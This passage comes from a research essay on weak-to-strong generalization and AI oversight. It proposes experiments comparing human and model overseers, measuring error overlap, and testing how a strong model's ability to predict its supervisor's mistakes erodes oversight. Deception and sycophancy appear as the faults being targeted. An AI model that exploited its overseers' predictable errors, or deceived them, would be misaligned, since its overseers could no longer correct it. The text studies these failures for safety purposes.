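Tests on other tasks gave mixed results. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method reached a PGR of 94% in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best reached 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. Wen and colleagues report that the method that brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4 had scored 78% on the small models, although Anthropic describes it as the most effective method in its summary. Wen and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear gain to weak preferences in the larger model, which gave the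 method too little information to correct the labels. They suspect that a better way of eliciting those preferences would help.

All these tests change the task or the models, but none replaces the weak model with a person, which is the change that matters most for the argument.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, later chose a problem that depends less on the analogy. They had agents look for training methods that reduce ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy. Public benchmarks measured success, so the agents did not have to convince a human reviewer. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, language models graded some of the benchmarks, so an error shared by the grader and the trained model could still inflate the results.

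### Better experiments

The most useful improvement would be for researchers to run *matched human and model arms*, two versions of an experiment that differ only in whether people or a model oversee. Both groups would see the same answers, arguments and instructions, and the model would be chosen so that its unaided accuracy matched the people's. Researchers could then compare how many of the overseen model's errors each group caught, how many correct answers each rejected, and how much the oversight method helped each group.

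Such a study would need each group to judge about 190 wrong answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between people's 37% and Gemini's 24%. If the overseen model is wrong one time in ten, researchers would have to collect about 1,900 answers to get that many wrong ones. They would need more if several judgments came from the same person or question.

Several people should judge each item, so that researchers can separate lasting differences between people and models from human inconsistency. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) illustrates why. On one dataset, the best model judge reached an agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.753, well below the human agreement of 0.920. On another, the best judge reached only 0.620, but this was higher than the human agreement of 0.562.

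Researchers could still use models for early screening, for example by trying fifty versions of a debate on model judges and then testing a few with human judges. Those few should include some that did poorly with models. Otherwise researchers would miss a method like consultancy in Khan's study, which helped people three times as much as it helped models.

#### Measuring human checking

Some oversight methods depend on human traits, such as attention, that a model cannot replicate. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc study a procedure in which a person makes a series of small checks on a claim and rejects it at the first failure. Suppose the claim is that a huge conference schedule meets all its requirements, and suppose a bad schedule would break at least 5% of them. A reviewer who checks 59 randomly chosen requirements has less than a 5% chance of passing a bad schedule.

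Every check can also reject a good schedule by mistake. A tired person who misreads one sound entry in 100 would wrongly reject a perfect schedule 45% of the time, compared with 6% for a model that misreads one in 1,000. Testing the procedure with the model would therefore make it look far more practical than it is for people. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc ran simulations with a model as the checker and state that these do not estimate human reliability.

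#### Supervisors with different training data

To test how much shared text matters, researchers could train two weak supervisors of the same size on separate collections of text, one similar to the strong model's pretraining data. They would adjust both supervisors to the same accuracy, have them label the same examples, and train separate copies of the strong model on each set of labels. A consistent difference in performance gap recovered (PGR) across several random seeds would show how much the usual setup depends on shared pretraining data.

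Burns and colleagues suggest a human version of the experiment, in which eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest current models. Children know much less than the models, and they did not learn what they know from Common Crawl. Their errors would still differ from those of adult experts facing a superhuman system, but if methods developed on small models also worked with children's labels, the case for using those methods in human oversight would have evidence from people as well as models.

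To avoid leakage, researchers would need to change the strong model instead. The Go program KataGo is a good candidate because it learned from its own games. Weak players could label positions as winning or losing, and researchers could test whether those labels draw out the program's superhuman judgment. Go has clear winners, so success there would not show whether the same approach works for medical or political advice.

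#### Reporting the overlap

Every experiment with a model overseer should report how the overseer's errors overlap with those of the model it oversees. A two-by-two table of right and wrong answers, along with how often the two models give the same wrong answer, is enough to start with. If the experiment also includes human overseers, the same table for them would show whether the model overseer was a harder or easier test of the oversight method than the humans were.

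Experiments should report figures for confident errors separately, since overseers most need to catch those. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, LLM judges gave the same answer as another automated judge in 242 of 252 verdicts on a sample of that judge's confident errors. Some of these apparent errors may be faults in the answer key, but an average over all errors would have hidden how rarely the LLM judges disagreed.

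#### Errors that are easy to copy

Imitation saliency is the hardest premise to test because the systems of concern do not yet exist, but researchers can still vary it deliberately. Before weak-to-strong training begins, they could show copies of the strong model different numbers of the supervisor's past verdicts on other questions, perhaps none, 1,000 and 100,000. They would measure how well each copy predicts the supervisor's errors on new questions, then train all the copies on the same weak labels.

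The result would be a curve of PGR against the student's ability to predict its supervisor. Printing the verdict in the prompt gives one end, where PGR is close to zero, but the shape in between matters more. If PGR stayed high until prediction was almost perfect, weak-to-strong methods might still work on a system that can predict its reviewers fairly well. If PGR dropped as soon as the student could predict a modest share of the errors, today's scores would be a poor guide to how well the methods work with human supervisors.

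Developers could already make the same measurement with people. They have large records of their reviewers' past judgments and could test how accurately current models predict when those reviewers are wrong. The results would place human supervisors on the curve, at least for today's models.
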